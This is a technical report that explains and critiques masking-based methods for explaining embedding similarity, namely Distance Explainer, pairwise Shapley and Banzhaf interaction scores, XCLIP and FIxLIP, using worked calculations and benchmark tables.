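Distance Explainer, which Meijer and Bos introduced in 2025 and revised for the XAI 2026 conference, finds regions of similarity and dissimilarity by ranking masks. It masks an item many times, sorts the masks by how close each masked copy is to the reference, and compares the masks at the two ends of the list. CorrRISE finds both kinds of region by correlating what each mask leaves visible with the resulting similarity. Distance Explainer works for any subject, not just faces, and the reference can be a caption as well as a photograph.

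### From masks to a map

With the default settings, the procedure has five steps:

1. Encode the reference once and keep its vector.
2. Draw 1,000 RISE masks on a grid of 8 × 8 cells, keeping about half of the cells each time, and apply each mask to the explained item.
3. Encode every masked copy and compute its cosine distance to the reference.
4. Rank the masks by distance and select the 10 per cent with the smallest distances (the near set) and the 10 per cent with the largest (the far set).
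5. Add up the masks in each set without weights, and subtract the far sum from the near sum.

If each set contains K masks, the score of a pixel p is, apart from a constant factor,

score(p) = (1/K) Σ Mᵢ(p) over the near set − (1/K) Σ Mᵢ(p) over the far set

If the masks contain only ones and zeros, a pixel's score is the share of near masks that keep it minus the share of far masks that keep it. The score is positive in similarity regions and negative in dissimilarity regions.

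A RISE mask has the value 1 where it keeps a pixel, so adding up high-distance masks marks the pixels that were visible when the item was far from the reference. The paper's wording makes it easy to get the signs in the formula above backwards. Meijer and Bos describe masks with high distances as helping to highlight "maximally salient regions", which a reader could take to mean the regions that the two items share. Later in the paper, they multiply the far masks by −1 before adding them to the near ones, which agrees with the formula.

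The three-region example confirms the signs, again with (1, 0) as the reference and an undefined cosine counted as 0. With only eight possible masks, taking a quarter of the masks from each end of the ranking is more practical than taking a tenth.

| Regions kept | Cosine distance | Set |
|---|---|---|
| A; A and C | 0 | Near |
| A and B; A, B and C | 0.168 | Neither |
| B; C; B and C; none | 1 | Far (four-way tie) |

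Both near masks keep A, neither keeps B, and one keeps C, so the averages are 1, 0 and 0.5. Averaging the four tied masks at the far end gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the far averages from the near ones gives 1 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C, so all three regions get the right sign.

The share of masks selected can affect the scores. If each set contained half of the masks, B would appear in half of the near masks and half of the far ones, and would score 0. B affects the distance only when A is visible, and its effect shows up only among the very nearest masks.

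dianna-ai's *distance_explainer*, the released software, takes the reference already encoded, so it can be anything the model accepts. The explained item needs a sensible way to hide its parts, and Meijer and Bos mapped only images.

### Bees, flies, cars and bicycles

For pairs of images, Meijer and Bos used the 1,000 class probabilities from ResNet50 as the embedding. When they compared a picture of a bee with a picture of a fly, the bee's wings brought it closer to the fly and the stripes on its back moved it away. In a picture containing both a dog and a car, the car reduced the distance to a reference picture of a car and the dog increased it. These effects were reversed when the reference was another dog. When they compared a flower with a car, the flower was a dissimilarity region and the map showed no similarity region.

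Some results were less predictable. The method picked out the labradoodle's eyes and collar as its most labradoodle-like parts, which surprised Meijer and Bos because they thought a person would also point to its fur. When they compared a car with a bicycle, the map marked most of the car as dissimilar, but it marked the wheels as neither dissimilar nor strongly similar. Meijer and Bos suggest that the classifier distinguishes car wheels from bicycle wheels to some extent.

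These image pairs test the method on a vector that is close to a list of labels. If the classifier is almost certain that the reference is a fly, the reference vector is close to 1 at "fly" and close to 0 everywhere else, so

cos(e, r) ≈ e(fly) / ‖e‖

where e(fly) is the probability of "fly" for the masked bee. The bee–fly map therefore shows mostly what an ordinary RISE map for the class "fly" would show, adjusted for how confident the classifier is. Meijer and Bos chose this vector because its coordinates have known meanings, which makes the maps easier to judge. But it says little about embeddings whose coordinates have no meaning of their own, and explaining those is the purpose of the method.

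The ten comparisons with captions are closer to that purpose, because they use CLIP embeddings. For example, Meijer and Bos compared the bee image with "a bee", "an image of a bee", "a bee sitting on a flower", "a flower" and "a fly". They found the maps convincing but slightly less sharp than those for image pairs, and suspected that the default settings suit CLIP less well.

All the examples come from five explained pictures, which Meijer and Bos chose by hand, expecting a particular result for most pairs. They judged the maps themselves and did not run a user study. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Distance Explainer experiment gallery* (2024) contains maps from the experiments, so readers can check more than the printed selection. A larger set of randomly chosen pairs would show how often the maps look this sensible.

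### Why RISE's weights failed

Meijer and Bos first tried to weight each mask by its distance, as RISE weights masks by a class probability. But the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so every mask had nearly the same weight. They then tried weights proportional to aᵈ, where d is the distance and a is about 20, to magnify the differences. They had to choose a new value of a for each item, and often so few masks dominated the sum that their shapes were visible in the map.

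Taken literally, that formula could not have magnified such small differences, because two distances 0.0001 apart would get weights in the ratio 20^0.0001, or about 1.0003. Either the program rescaled the distances first, or the distances varied much more for some pairs. They did vary much more for the two bees in Meijer and Bos's deletion test, where the distance rose from almost 0 to almost its maximum.

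A short calculation, which is not in the paper and uses round numbers, shows why nearly equal weights ruin a RISE map. Let sᵢ be the weight of mask i, and let a bar stand for an average over all N masks. Leaving out RISE's constant factor, the weighted sum in Petsiuk and colleagues' formula splits into two terms:

(1/N) Σ sᵢ Mᵢ(p) = s̄ · M̄(p) + (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(Mᵢ(p) − M̄(p))

The first term is the mean weight times the proportion of masks that keep the pixel. The second is the covariance between the weights and the pixel's visibility, and only this term depends on whether the pixel matters.

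With an unlimited number of masks, the first term would be the same for every pixel and therefore harmless. But if 1,000 masks each keep a pixel with probability one half, some pixels will by chance be visible 480 times and others 520 times. The standard deviation of M̄(p) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158. With a mean similarity of 0.7, the first term varies by about 0.7 × 0.0158 ≈ 0.011 from pixel to pixel.

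The covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.0001 for the similarities and 0.5 for the mask values, the signal is at most 0.00005, and the noise is more than 200 times as large. The noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of masks, so reducing it to the size of the largest possible signal would take 49 million masks. With fewer masks, the map mainly shows which pixels the masks happened to keep, and the same masks would produce almost the same map for any two items. RISE's soft-edged masks vary less than masks of ones and zeros, but this shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion.

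The noise also depends on the arbitrary choice between similarity and distance as weights. For two items with a similarity near 0, similarity weights have a mean near 0 and distance weights have a mean near 1. Both contain the same information, but the distance weights produce far more noise.

### Correlation and ranking compared with weighting

Correlation removes the first term because it subtracts the mean similarity before multiplying. Ranking removes it too, since adding the same amount to every distance leaves the order unchanged. A pixel that the masks kept unusually often tends to appear unusually often in both the near and the far set, so the subtraction between the two sets cancels the excess.

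An even simpler remedy is to divide the weighted sum by the total mask weight at each pixel, as RELAX's program does. This gives s̄ plus the covariance divided by M̄(p), so the large term becomes the same constant everywhere. Weighting would therefore have worked for small differences if Meijer and Bos had normalised each pixel this way or subtracted the mean from the weights.

The table compares the rules for a pixel whose visibility has a correlation of 0.3 with the similarity. The assumptions are the same as before, and the ranking rows also require the similarities to follow a bell curve. Chance variation is the standard deviation of the score of a pixel that has no effect.

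| Rule | Effect of the pixel | Chance variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE weights | 0.000015 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Weights minus their mean | 0.000015 | 0.0000016 | 9.5 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.032 | 9.5 |
| Ranking, 10% from each end | 0.53 | 0.071 | 7.4 |
| Ranking, 50% from each end | 0.24 | 0.032 | 7.6 |

Ranking needs about 1.6 times as many masks as correlation to reach the same clarity, because it ignores the sizes of the differences and, with the default settings, discards 800 of the 1,000 masks. However, it prevents a single extreme distance from dominating the map.

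The last two rows have almost the same ratio, which fits what Meijer and Bos saw when they varied the share of masks selected for the bee and the fly. The highlighted regions and the amount of noise changed little between 10 and 50 per cent. Each mask added by a wider selection is less informative, and maps made only from masks in the middle of the ranking contained hardly any signal.

They also made maps from the near set alone and from the far set alone. After reversing the sign of one map, they found almost the same pattern in both, so they combined the two sets. The sets may not agree for every pair, however. In the three-region example, B is missing from the near set but has an ordinary share of the far set, so only the near set shows its influence.

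Weights can also be too noisy when the differences are much larger than 0.0001. For example, S-RISE, by Lu and Ebrahimi, weights its 1,000 masks by raw similarity. If the similarities had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a pixel with a correlation of 0.3 would produce a signal only about two-thirds as large as the chance variation. Some of the detail in such maps may therefore come from the masks.

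Like correlation, ranking loses the size of the effect. Distance Explainer always selects the nearest and farthest 10 per cent of masks, even when their distances differ only by rounding errors. The map can therefore look as strong for a pair whose distance hardly responds to masking as for one whose distance changes completely. Printing the average distances of the near and far sets next to the map would show the size of the effect without more model runs. Weights with the mean subtracted are better for comparing pairs because they keep the size of the effect in the map itself.

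### How much of the image to keep

How much of the image each mask keeps can change what the map shows. When Meijer and Bos compared a picture of a car with the caption "a bicycle", keeping between 1 and 10 per cent of the image made the wheels stand out, especially their lower edges. Keeping between 20 and 90 per cent highlighted the body of the car. Both patterns were visible only at 20 per cent, and neither was clear.

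The two ranges measure different effects. On an 8 × 8 grid, a mask that keeps 5 per cent leaves about three cells visible, so the map shows what a fragment suggests almost on its own. A wheel in an otherwise blank picture could belong to a bicycle. A mask that keeps 90 per cent hides about six cells, so the map shows what changes when a nearly complete picture loses a part. When most of the car is visible, a wheel is probably just part of a car. Neither map is more correct, but a user who makes only the default map will miss the wheels.

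At the lowest setting, if each of the 64 cells has a 1 per cent chance of being visible, about 53 per cent of the masks hide the whole picture. These masks all produce the same blank picture, so they tie in the ranking. If the blank picture ranks at one end, the set of masks taken from that end is made up of empty masks and contributes nothing to the map. Nearly blank pictures are also off-distribution inputs, and Meijer and Bos kept RISE's way of filling the hidden parts, which they call simplistic.

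For the bee and its captions, the method worked best when the masks kept 40 to 60 per cent of the pixels. Towards either extreme, the maps became fainter and noisy spots appeared. The fading is unavoidable because a pixel that nearly every mask keeps, or nearly every mask hides, must be kept about equally often in the near and far sets.

Meijer and Bos recommend trying several proportions for each new item, and suggest that future work could combine the resulting maps. But a user who makes five maps and keeps only the most sensible-looking one will tend to find what they expected, a risk they can avoid by showing all five.

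### The grid and the number of masks

Grids of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 cells were too coarse to separate the parts of the bee, while grids of 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 outlined its wings more precisely. With more than 32 cells along each side, noise made the maps useless. A follow-up run with more masks removed this noise, but comparisons with captions needed more masks than image pairs did for equally clean maps.

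A finer grid needs more masks because each cell has less influence on the distance. If the influence is spread evenly over all the cells, going from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 reduces each cell's correlation with the distance to a quarter. Reaching the same clarity then takes 16 times as many masks, or 16,000 instead of 1,000.

Meijer and Bos ran the method repeatedly with different random seeds to measure how much a map depends on the random draw of masks. The table gives the standard deviation of a pixel's score across runs, averaged over the image. The last column is a prediction from the masks alone and is not in the paper.

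| Masks | Bee and fly | Flower and car | Dog with car, and car | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.033 |

The variation falls almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N. Starting from 0.139 for 100 masks, this rule gives 0.062 for 500 and 0.031 for 2,000. The prediction is based on the values of RISE's soft-edged masks, which have a standard deviation of about one third when half the cells are kept. The difference between two averages of K such masks then has a standard deviation of ⅓ × √(2/K), where K is a tenth of the number of masks.

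The prediction is close even though it uses no information about the pictures or the model, which explains why the three pairs have nearly identical values. The table therefore shows how precisely a given number of masks determines a map, not whether the map is right. For the default 1,000 masks, the same formula gives 0.047. About three of the 64 cells would score beyond ±0.09 by chance, so small, isolated spots of that strength are not worth interpreting.

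The default number of masks was enough for most of the examples. In one exception, Meijer and Bos compared a picture of a dog and two partly hidden cars with the caption "a dog". The dog and the cars were stable in the map after 1,000 masks, but a dissimilarity region on one of the wheels took around 5,000. The map of a flower compared with "a car" also needed about 5,000. Running the method with two seeds and comparing the maps is an easy way to find out which details to trust.

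### Deletion in both directions

Meijer and Bos tested their maps by deleting pixels in three orders: strongest similarity regions first, strongest dissimilarity regions first, and at random. They discuss two image pairs in detail, the bee with the fly and the bee with another bee.

For the bee and the fly, deleting the least fly-like pixels first reduced the distance considerably, as expected if those pixels increase it. Deleting the most fly-like pixels first had little more effect than deleting pixels at random. The test thus confirmed the dissimilarity regions, such as the stripes, but not the similarity regions, such as the wings.

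Meijer and Bos explain that the classifier was already confident that the picture showed a bee, not a fly, so its similarity to the reference could hardly fall further. Suppose, for example, that the classifier gives the picture a probability of 0.98 for "bee" and 0.001 for "fly", and is certain that the reference is a fly. The cosine distance is about 0.999, and it cannot exceed 1 because probabilities are never negative. Deleting the wings could therefore raise it by no more than about 0.001. If deleting the stripes left the classifier unsure, with 0.5 for "bee" and 0.05 for "fly", the distance would fall to about 0.90.

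The two bees have the opposite problem, because their distance starts near 0 and can hardly fall further. Deleting the most bee-like pixels first raised the distance almost to its maximum after 15 per cent of the pixels were gone, whereas random deletion had little effect for the first 55 per cent. This is good evidence for the similarity regions. In the third order, the distance hardly changed until the last 5 per cent of the pixels, so the few pixels the map ranked most bee-like were enough to preserve the label.

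Each pair could therefore test only one half of its map. A pair at a middling distance could test both halves, because deletion could move the distance in either direction. CLIP would also be better for this test, because its distance doesn't depend on a single label.

A large distance is also ambiguous in these tests. Meijer and Bos write that removing the most bee-like pixels moves the bee image to another class, perhaps "flower". They also calculate that a completely undecided classifier would be 0.979 away from a confident "bee". That is the Euclidean distance; the cosine distance, which their method uses, is 0.968. A distance close to 1 could therefore mean that the classifier chose another label or that it became unsure.

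They noticed that the bee's striped rear hardly mattered when comparing the two bees, and suggested this was because the stripes on the reference bee have less contrast. This explanation is doubtful because the method uses only the reference's class probabilities. A bee with faint stripes gives nearly the same probabilities as a bee with bold ones if the classifier is equally sure of both. Other parts of the bee may be enough for the classifier to label it.

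### Noisy inputs and shuffled weights

To test whether small changes to the picture alter the map, Meijer and Bos added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the pixel range and repeated this 20 times. The maps changed by an average of 6 per cent for the bee and the fly and 4 per cent for the two bees. Both figures are low, but the test used the same 500 masks each time, so it doesn't measure the variation between seeds. A low figure also doesn't show that a map is useful. The failed RISE weights would have passed easily, because their map mostly showed the masks, which stayed the same.

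For the parameter randomisation test, Meijer and Bos switched to VGG16, a classifier with 16 weight layers. They ran the test with Quantus, a software toolkit for testing explanations, which offers cascading and independent forms of the test and can also run the cascade from the input up. Quantus shuffled the weights within each layer. Meijer and Bos then computed the rank correlation between the new map of the bee and the original one, again with the fly as the reference.

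In both cascades, the correlations were low from the first layer on. They ranged from −0.27 to 0.28 in the cascade from the output down, and from −0.18 to 0.30 in the one from the input up. The correlation between two unrelated maps on a grid of 64 cells would often differ from zero by 0.12 or more, and sometimes by twice that, so these values are about what one would expect if the shuffled networks had nothing in common with the original.

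Shuffling one layer at a time gave a very different result. Shuffling any of the first three layers gave a correlation of about 0.1, but shuffling layer 4 gave 0.92, and nine of the next eleven layers gave between 0.41 and 0.67. Only the last layer was low again, at 0.18. Adebayo and colleagues designed this form of the test to isolate how much a map depends on each layer. By that standard, the map hardly depended on layer 4, which is hard to reconcile with Meijer and Bos's overall conclusion that the maps depend strongly on the model.

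Low correlations are possible in this form of the test. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports low correlations for every layer when the layers were randomised separately, using its own method for explaining classifiers. That test used other networks, however, so it does not show which of the two methods is better.

Meijer and Bos say they do not fully understand the result. They suggest that the weights in some layers may vary so little that shuffling them hardly changes the output. They also found that two versions of the test gave different maps when only the first layer was shuffled, although they used the same seeds and should have agreed. The test itself may therefore be faulty.

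The low correlations in the cascades also need careful interpretation. Hedström et al. (2024) found that the test's similarity measures favour noisy explanation methods, because noise alone makes two maps differ. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* warns against using the test as the main criterion for choosing a method, because it ranks methods differently from tests of whether the highlighted parts affect the output.

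Comparing the vectors that the original and shuffled networks return for the same masked copies would help explain the puzzling result for layer 4, because it would show whether the shuffling had any real effect. Distance Explainer uses only these vectors from the model, so a nearly unchanged map means that both networks put the copies in nearly the same order. If the vectors barely changed, the map should have stayed nearly the same too, and the high correlation is due to VGG16 or the shuffling software rather than the method.

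## Masking both inputs to find which parts match which

Distance Explainer masks only one of the two items. Other methods mask both and score every pair of parts to find which parts match.

### What a one-sided map loses

Suppose a query has two parts with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The encoder adds up the parts of each item, and the similarity is the dot product of the two sums. One candidate has the same two parts as the query, and another has two parts that are each (0.5, 0.5). Both candidates add up to (1, 1), so both have a similarity of 2 to the query.

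Hiding either part of the query lowers the similarity by 1, whichever candidate is the reference. Hiding either part of a candidate also lowers it by 1. Every one-sided map therefore gives every part the same score, even though the parts match in different ways:

| Query part | First candidate, (1, 0) | First candidate, (0, 1) | Second candidate, (0.5, 0.5) | Second candidate, (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
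| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first candidate, each part matches only one of the query's two parts. In the second, every part half-matches both. A one-sided map contains only the row totals or the column totals of a candidate's table of part-to-part matches, and different tables can have the same totals.

Masking can recover the individual entries. Let s be the similarity of the intact items, and hide part i of one item, part j of the other, and then both:

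interaction(i, j) = s − s(without i) − s(without j) + s(without both)

This gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for the query part (1, 0) and the matching part of the first candidate, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the same query part and the candidate's other part. Interactions in this simple encoder don't depend on what else is visible, but in a real encoder, the interaction between a word and a wheel may depend on whether a second wheel is visible. A method therefore needs a rule for averaging over which other parts are visible or hidden.

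### Shapley values and their extension to pairs

Cooperative game theory supplies such rules. It studies how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the parts of the input, and the payout v(S) is the similarity when only the parts in the set S are visible. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

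where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in similarity when i appears, taken over every order in which the parts could appear one by one.

In the three-region example from the start of the report, with (1, 0) as the reference, A gets 0.916, B gets −0.084 and C gets 0. These scores add up to 0.832, the similarity of the full image, unlike the effects of hiding one region at a time. The Shapley value is the only rule that always makes the scores add up in this way, gives zero to parts that never matter, gives interchangeable parts equal scores, and adds each part's scores when games are added together.

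*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) applied this theory to image search. If the players are the parts of one image, the theory gives one-sided maps, including search versions of LIME and of SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. For pairs, the players are the parts of both images, and v(S) is the similarity after masking both.

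To divide the similarity among pairs, the group used an idea called the Harsanyi dividend. The dividend of a group of parts is what the group adds to the similarity beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For two parts, it is their interaction when everything else is hidden. Shapley values come from splitting each group's dividend equally among its members. The Shapley–Taylor index splits it equally among the group's pairs instead:

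φ(i, j) = Σ dividend(T) / (number of pairs in T)

The sum runs over every group T that contains both i and j. A group of three has three pairs, so each pair gets a third of the group's dividend.

Some networks average their features over all positions and compare the averages by dot product. For these networks, Hamilton and colleagues proved that the index is the dot product of the features at the two positions, apart from a constant. The table above is a small example. This formula doesn't hold for cosine similarity, so they estimate the index by regression. They mask both images at random and fit a constant, a weight for each part and a weight for each pair. In tests on small random networks with 15 inputs, the regression often needed about a tenth as many model runs as earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy.

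However, the regression relies heavily on nearly empty images. The group divided each image into about 50 superpixels, giving about 100 parts per pair. With 100 parts, their formula gives 47 per cent of the weight to masks that keep only two parts, and 75 per cent to masks that keep two to five. The regression must also almost exactly match the results for masks that keep one part or none. The hidden parts are blurred instead of black, but the resulting images are still far from anything in the training data.

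### Why one result ranks above another

A search user may want to know why one result ranks above the next. Hamilton and colleagues answer this by filling the hidden parts with features from the lower-ranked result. In the simple averaging network, the score of position p is then, apart from a constant,

score(p) = x̄ · (yₚ − bₚ)

where x̄ is the average feature vector of the query, yₚ is the feature vector of the better result at p, and bₚ is that of the other result at the same position. The scores add up to the better result's lead in similarity.

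In one example, the query and the best result both showed a guitar player, and the second-best result showed a guitar without a player. An ordinary map of the best result highlighted the guitar. A map of the best result relative to the second-best highlighted the player, because the guitar appeared in both results.

COCOA also explains a comparison, but it uses the alternative (its foil) as a second reference, not as the fill value. Using the alternative as the fill value makes the map depend on where things are in the two pictures. Suppose x̄ is (1, 1), and the best result has a player (0, 1) on the left and a guitar (1, 0) on the right. If the other result has a blank wall (0, 0) on the left and a guitar on the right, the left side scores 1 and the right side 0, so the map correctly highlights the player. If the other result has the guitar on the left and the wall on the right, the left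 side scores 0 and the right side 1, so the map highlights the guitar, although the player is still the only difference in content. Averaging over several shifted or mirrored copies of the alternative would reduce this problem.

### Results on PascalVOC and MS COCO

Hamilton and colleagues tested their methods on pairs of photographs that contain the same kind of object. For one-sided maps, they blurred the 30 per cent of pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the cosine similarity fell. On PascalVOC, it fell by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the network, with Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for nested squares, and by 0.11 to 0.22 with SBSM. On MS COCO, it fell by 0.14 to 0.37 with Partition SHAP and by 0.10 to 0.25 with SBSM. SBSM's block had 4,761 positions and the SHAP methods used 5,000 runs, so the number of model runs doesn't explain the difference.

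To test pair scores, the group took the outline of an object in one photograph and used the scores to find the corresponding region in the other. They then hid everything except the two regions and measured the similarity again. If the regions do correspond, the similarity should be high.

| Network | PascalVOC, SBSM | PascalVOC, LIME or Kernel SHAP | MS COCO, SBSM | MS COCO, LIME or Kernel SHAP |
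|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| VGG11 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The group extended all three methods to pairs. LIME and Kernel SHAP share a column because they located the matching region equally well in all eight cases. Kernel SHAP uses the weights that game theory prescribes, and LIME does not. These weights didn't visibly improve how well the method located the region, but they did bring the sum of its scores to within 0.01 of the correct value, compared with between 0.06 and 0.15 for LIME.

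LIME and Kernel SHAP both beat SBSM, but this does not cleanly test regression against a sliding block. They masked superpixels, which follow the outlines of objects, while SBSM masked squares. Using superpixels probably helped even more when the region each method found was compared with the object's true outline. On PascalVOC, the overlap was 0.66 to 0.70 for the superpixel methods and 0.54 to 0.57 for SBSM. The pairwise version of SBSM also does not isolate the interaction between the two blocks, because it uses only the effect of hiding both together and never subtracts the effect of hiding each one alone.

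### Which word matches which part of the picture

Pair scores are especially useful for image–caption encoders such as CLIP, because they can link each word to a place in the picture. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) scores every pair of an image patch and a caption token, which is a word or a piece of one. The method, which later work calls XCLIP, applies the interaction formula above to the whole image and the whole caption, with a black image and a caption of padding tokens as the blank inputs. It then divides the result among the pairs using integrated Jacobians, which add up gradients along a path from the blank inputs to the real ones. XCLIP therefore needs access to the model's internals.

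The group tested it on about 3,500 COCO photographs with captions. In OpenAI's original CLIP model, the patch with the highest score for an object's name lay inside that object's box 79.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for InteractionLIME, which masks both inputs and fits weights for pairs. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the figures were 72.1 and 33.1 per cent. InteractionLIME's code was not available, so Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version. Its lower scores may come partly from their settings, or from its formula, which has no terms for single parts.

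Pair scores can also reveal mismatches. In photographs with two kinds of object, the score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases, and the score between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6 per cent. So CLIP often lowers the similarity when a word and an object don't match. But the group examined about 200 of the worst cases for each of three models, and about half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields. In these scenes, a word often had a positive score with the wrong object.

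XCLIP scores patches at a late layer of the network, where each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. This limits these maps, because a score at one position may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

### FIxLIP: fitting single parts and pairs together

FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, needs only the embeddings. It treats all the image patches and caption tokens as players in one game and works in four steps:

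1. Draw a set of image masks and a set of caption masks, keeping each part with probability p. A hidden patch takes the average colour of the training images, and the text encoder ignores hidden tokens.
2. Encode every masked image and every masked caption once.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every masked image and every masked caption.
4. Find the scores that best reproduce these similarities when added up.

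For a mask M, which lists the visible parts of both inputs, the sum is

v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

Here e₀ is a constant, eᵢ is the score of a single visible part, and eᵢⱼ is the score of a pair of visible parts. A pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. Least squares finds the scores that minimise the average of (v(M) − v̂(M))² over the sampled masks, where v(M) is the real similarity.

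The probability p determines which masks matter most. At p = 0.7, a typical mask keeps 70 per cent of the patches and words, so the input still resembles a photograph and a caption. At p = 0.3, most of both is missing. Baniecki and colleagues prefer high values where off-distribution inputs are a concern. They also found that scores fitted at p = 0.7 predicted similarities for heavily masked inputs better than scores fitted at p = 0.3 did for lightly masked ones.

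The fitted pair scores estimate the weighted Banzhaf index, which is the average interaction between two parts when each of the other parts is randomly kept with probability p. For a single part, the weighted Banzhaf value is the average change in similarity when that part is added. At p = 0.5, every combination of the other parts counts equally, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf index.

Shapley values use a different average, which gives each possible number of visible parts the same total weight, so almost blank and almost complete inputs count as much as half-masked ones. This is equivalent to averaging the weighted Banzhaf value over all values of p from 0 to 1. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the whole. If the similarity is 1 when all three parts are visible and 0 otherwise, each part has a Shapley value of 1/3 but an ordinary Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf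 values add up to only 3/4.

One can turn a FIxLIP explanation back into a one-sided or ordinary heat map with the formula

score(i) = eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

but the result can depend strongly on p. For the two garments with matching buttons described earlier, the fit gives each button −0.5 and the pair +1.0. A button's score in the heat map is then p − 0.5, which is negative, zero or positive depending on p, while the pair's score is always +1.0.

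### Reusing the masks

FIxLIP uses the shortcut described earlier for pairs of images, so m masks for each input give m² similarities from 2m encoder runs. The main experiments used 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) similarities for each explanation. For 49 patches and 20 tokens, the default settings would draw about 3,500 image masks and 600 caption masks, which would take only about 4,100 encoder runs.

The m² similarities are not independent, because each masked image appears in many of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove bounds on how much precision this loses. With 1,000 masks for each input, the million similarities estimate the fitting error as precisely as somewhere between 500 and a million independent ones would. In a test on SigLIP-2, a newer encoder of the same type, reusing masks made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster.

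This is also a reason to choose Banzhaf over Shapley. Image and caption masks can be drawn separately because, under the Banzhaf weights, each part is kept independently of the others. No one knows whether the weights of the corresponding Shapley method can be separated this way. The Shapley version of FIxLIP therefore drew a joint mask for every similarity and computed only 2¹⁷ similarities, or about 131,000, in a similar time.

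### A test on four photographs in one

To check whether an explanation can tell objects apart, Baniecki and colleagues arranged four photographs in a square and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. They expected "banana" to have positive scores with patches of the banana photograph and negative scores with the rest. The recognition score is the share of the total word–patch weight that has the expected sign, so 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over 500 such images for the CLIP version with 49 patches.

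| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients, single parts) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single parts) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
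| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that score single parts fall behind as the caption names more objects, because they have only one image map for all the words. With four objects, every patch is in the right place for one word and the wrong place for the other three. Wherever its highlights are, a map with only positive scores therefore gets 0.25, and a map with a share f of its weight negative gets 0.25 + 0.5f. The low scores in the last column confirm that a single map cannot link words to places, but they don't measure whether the map highlights the patches that matter overall.

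Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the baseline for a random explanation, which is correct if all its pair scores are positive. If their signs were random, the baseline would be 0.5, because half of them would have the expected sign. XCLIP and FIxLIP still score far above 0.5.

FIxLIP leads when the caption names one object, and XCLIP leads when it names more. The group notes that XCLIP specialises in word–patch pairs, the only scores this test counts. The test also assumes that CLIP links each word to the right photograph. If the model confuses a husky with a cat, an accurate explanation loses points. In a separate comparison with four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.85 on CLIP and 0.89 on SigLIP-2. The difference could mean that SigLIP-2 separates the objects better, that it is easier to explain, or both.

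### Deleting parts of the image and the caption together

XCLIP does much worse when the test removes patches and words together. For each number of visible parts, Baniecki and colleagues used an explanation to find the combinations with the highest and lowest predicted similarity. They then measured the real similarities and computed the area between the two resulting curves, averaged over 1,000 COCO pairs. FIxLIP did best, while XCLIP and Grad-ECLIP often failed to find the combinations that mattered.

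Baniecki and colleagues think XCLIP fails because it scores only word–patch pairs, leaving out single parts and pairs within the same input. Suppose a word raises the similarity by 0.1 with every image, even a black one. The interaction formula adds this 0.1 for the real image and subtracts it for the black one, so XCLIP assigns the word no effect, although deleting it lowers the similarity by 0.1. XCLIP also cannot detect when two words repeat each other, in which case deleting one may not lower the similarity.

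XCLIP does well when only one input changes. Moeller and colleagues left the caption intact and deleted image patches, starting with the highest-scoring. The area under the similarity curve was 16.3 for XCLIP, 20.3 for InteractionLIME and 20.5 for a random order, where lower is better. When they inserted patches instead, the area was 24.4 for XCLIP, 20.6 for InteractionLIME and 20.5 for a random order, where higher is better. With the whole caption in place, a method can rank the patches without knowing how the words affect one another, so the results don't conflict.

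The joint test favours FIxLIP partly because FIxLIP is fitted to the similarities of masked inputs, which the test also measures. It also rewards finding mismatches between image and caption, which often lower the similarity more than removing the important parts does. In one example, FIxLIP hid the faces of a man and a child in the photograph but kept the words "man", "child" and "smiling" in the caption, and the similarity fell below its value for two blank inputs. A method that scores only single parts cannot find such a mismatch deliberately, because it ranks each part regardless of what else is visible. The test shows that FIxLIP predicts how CLIP responds to combinations of parts, which most users don't expect from a heat map.

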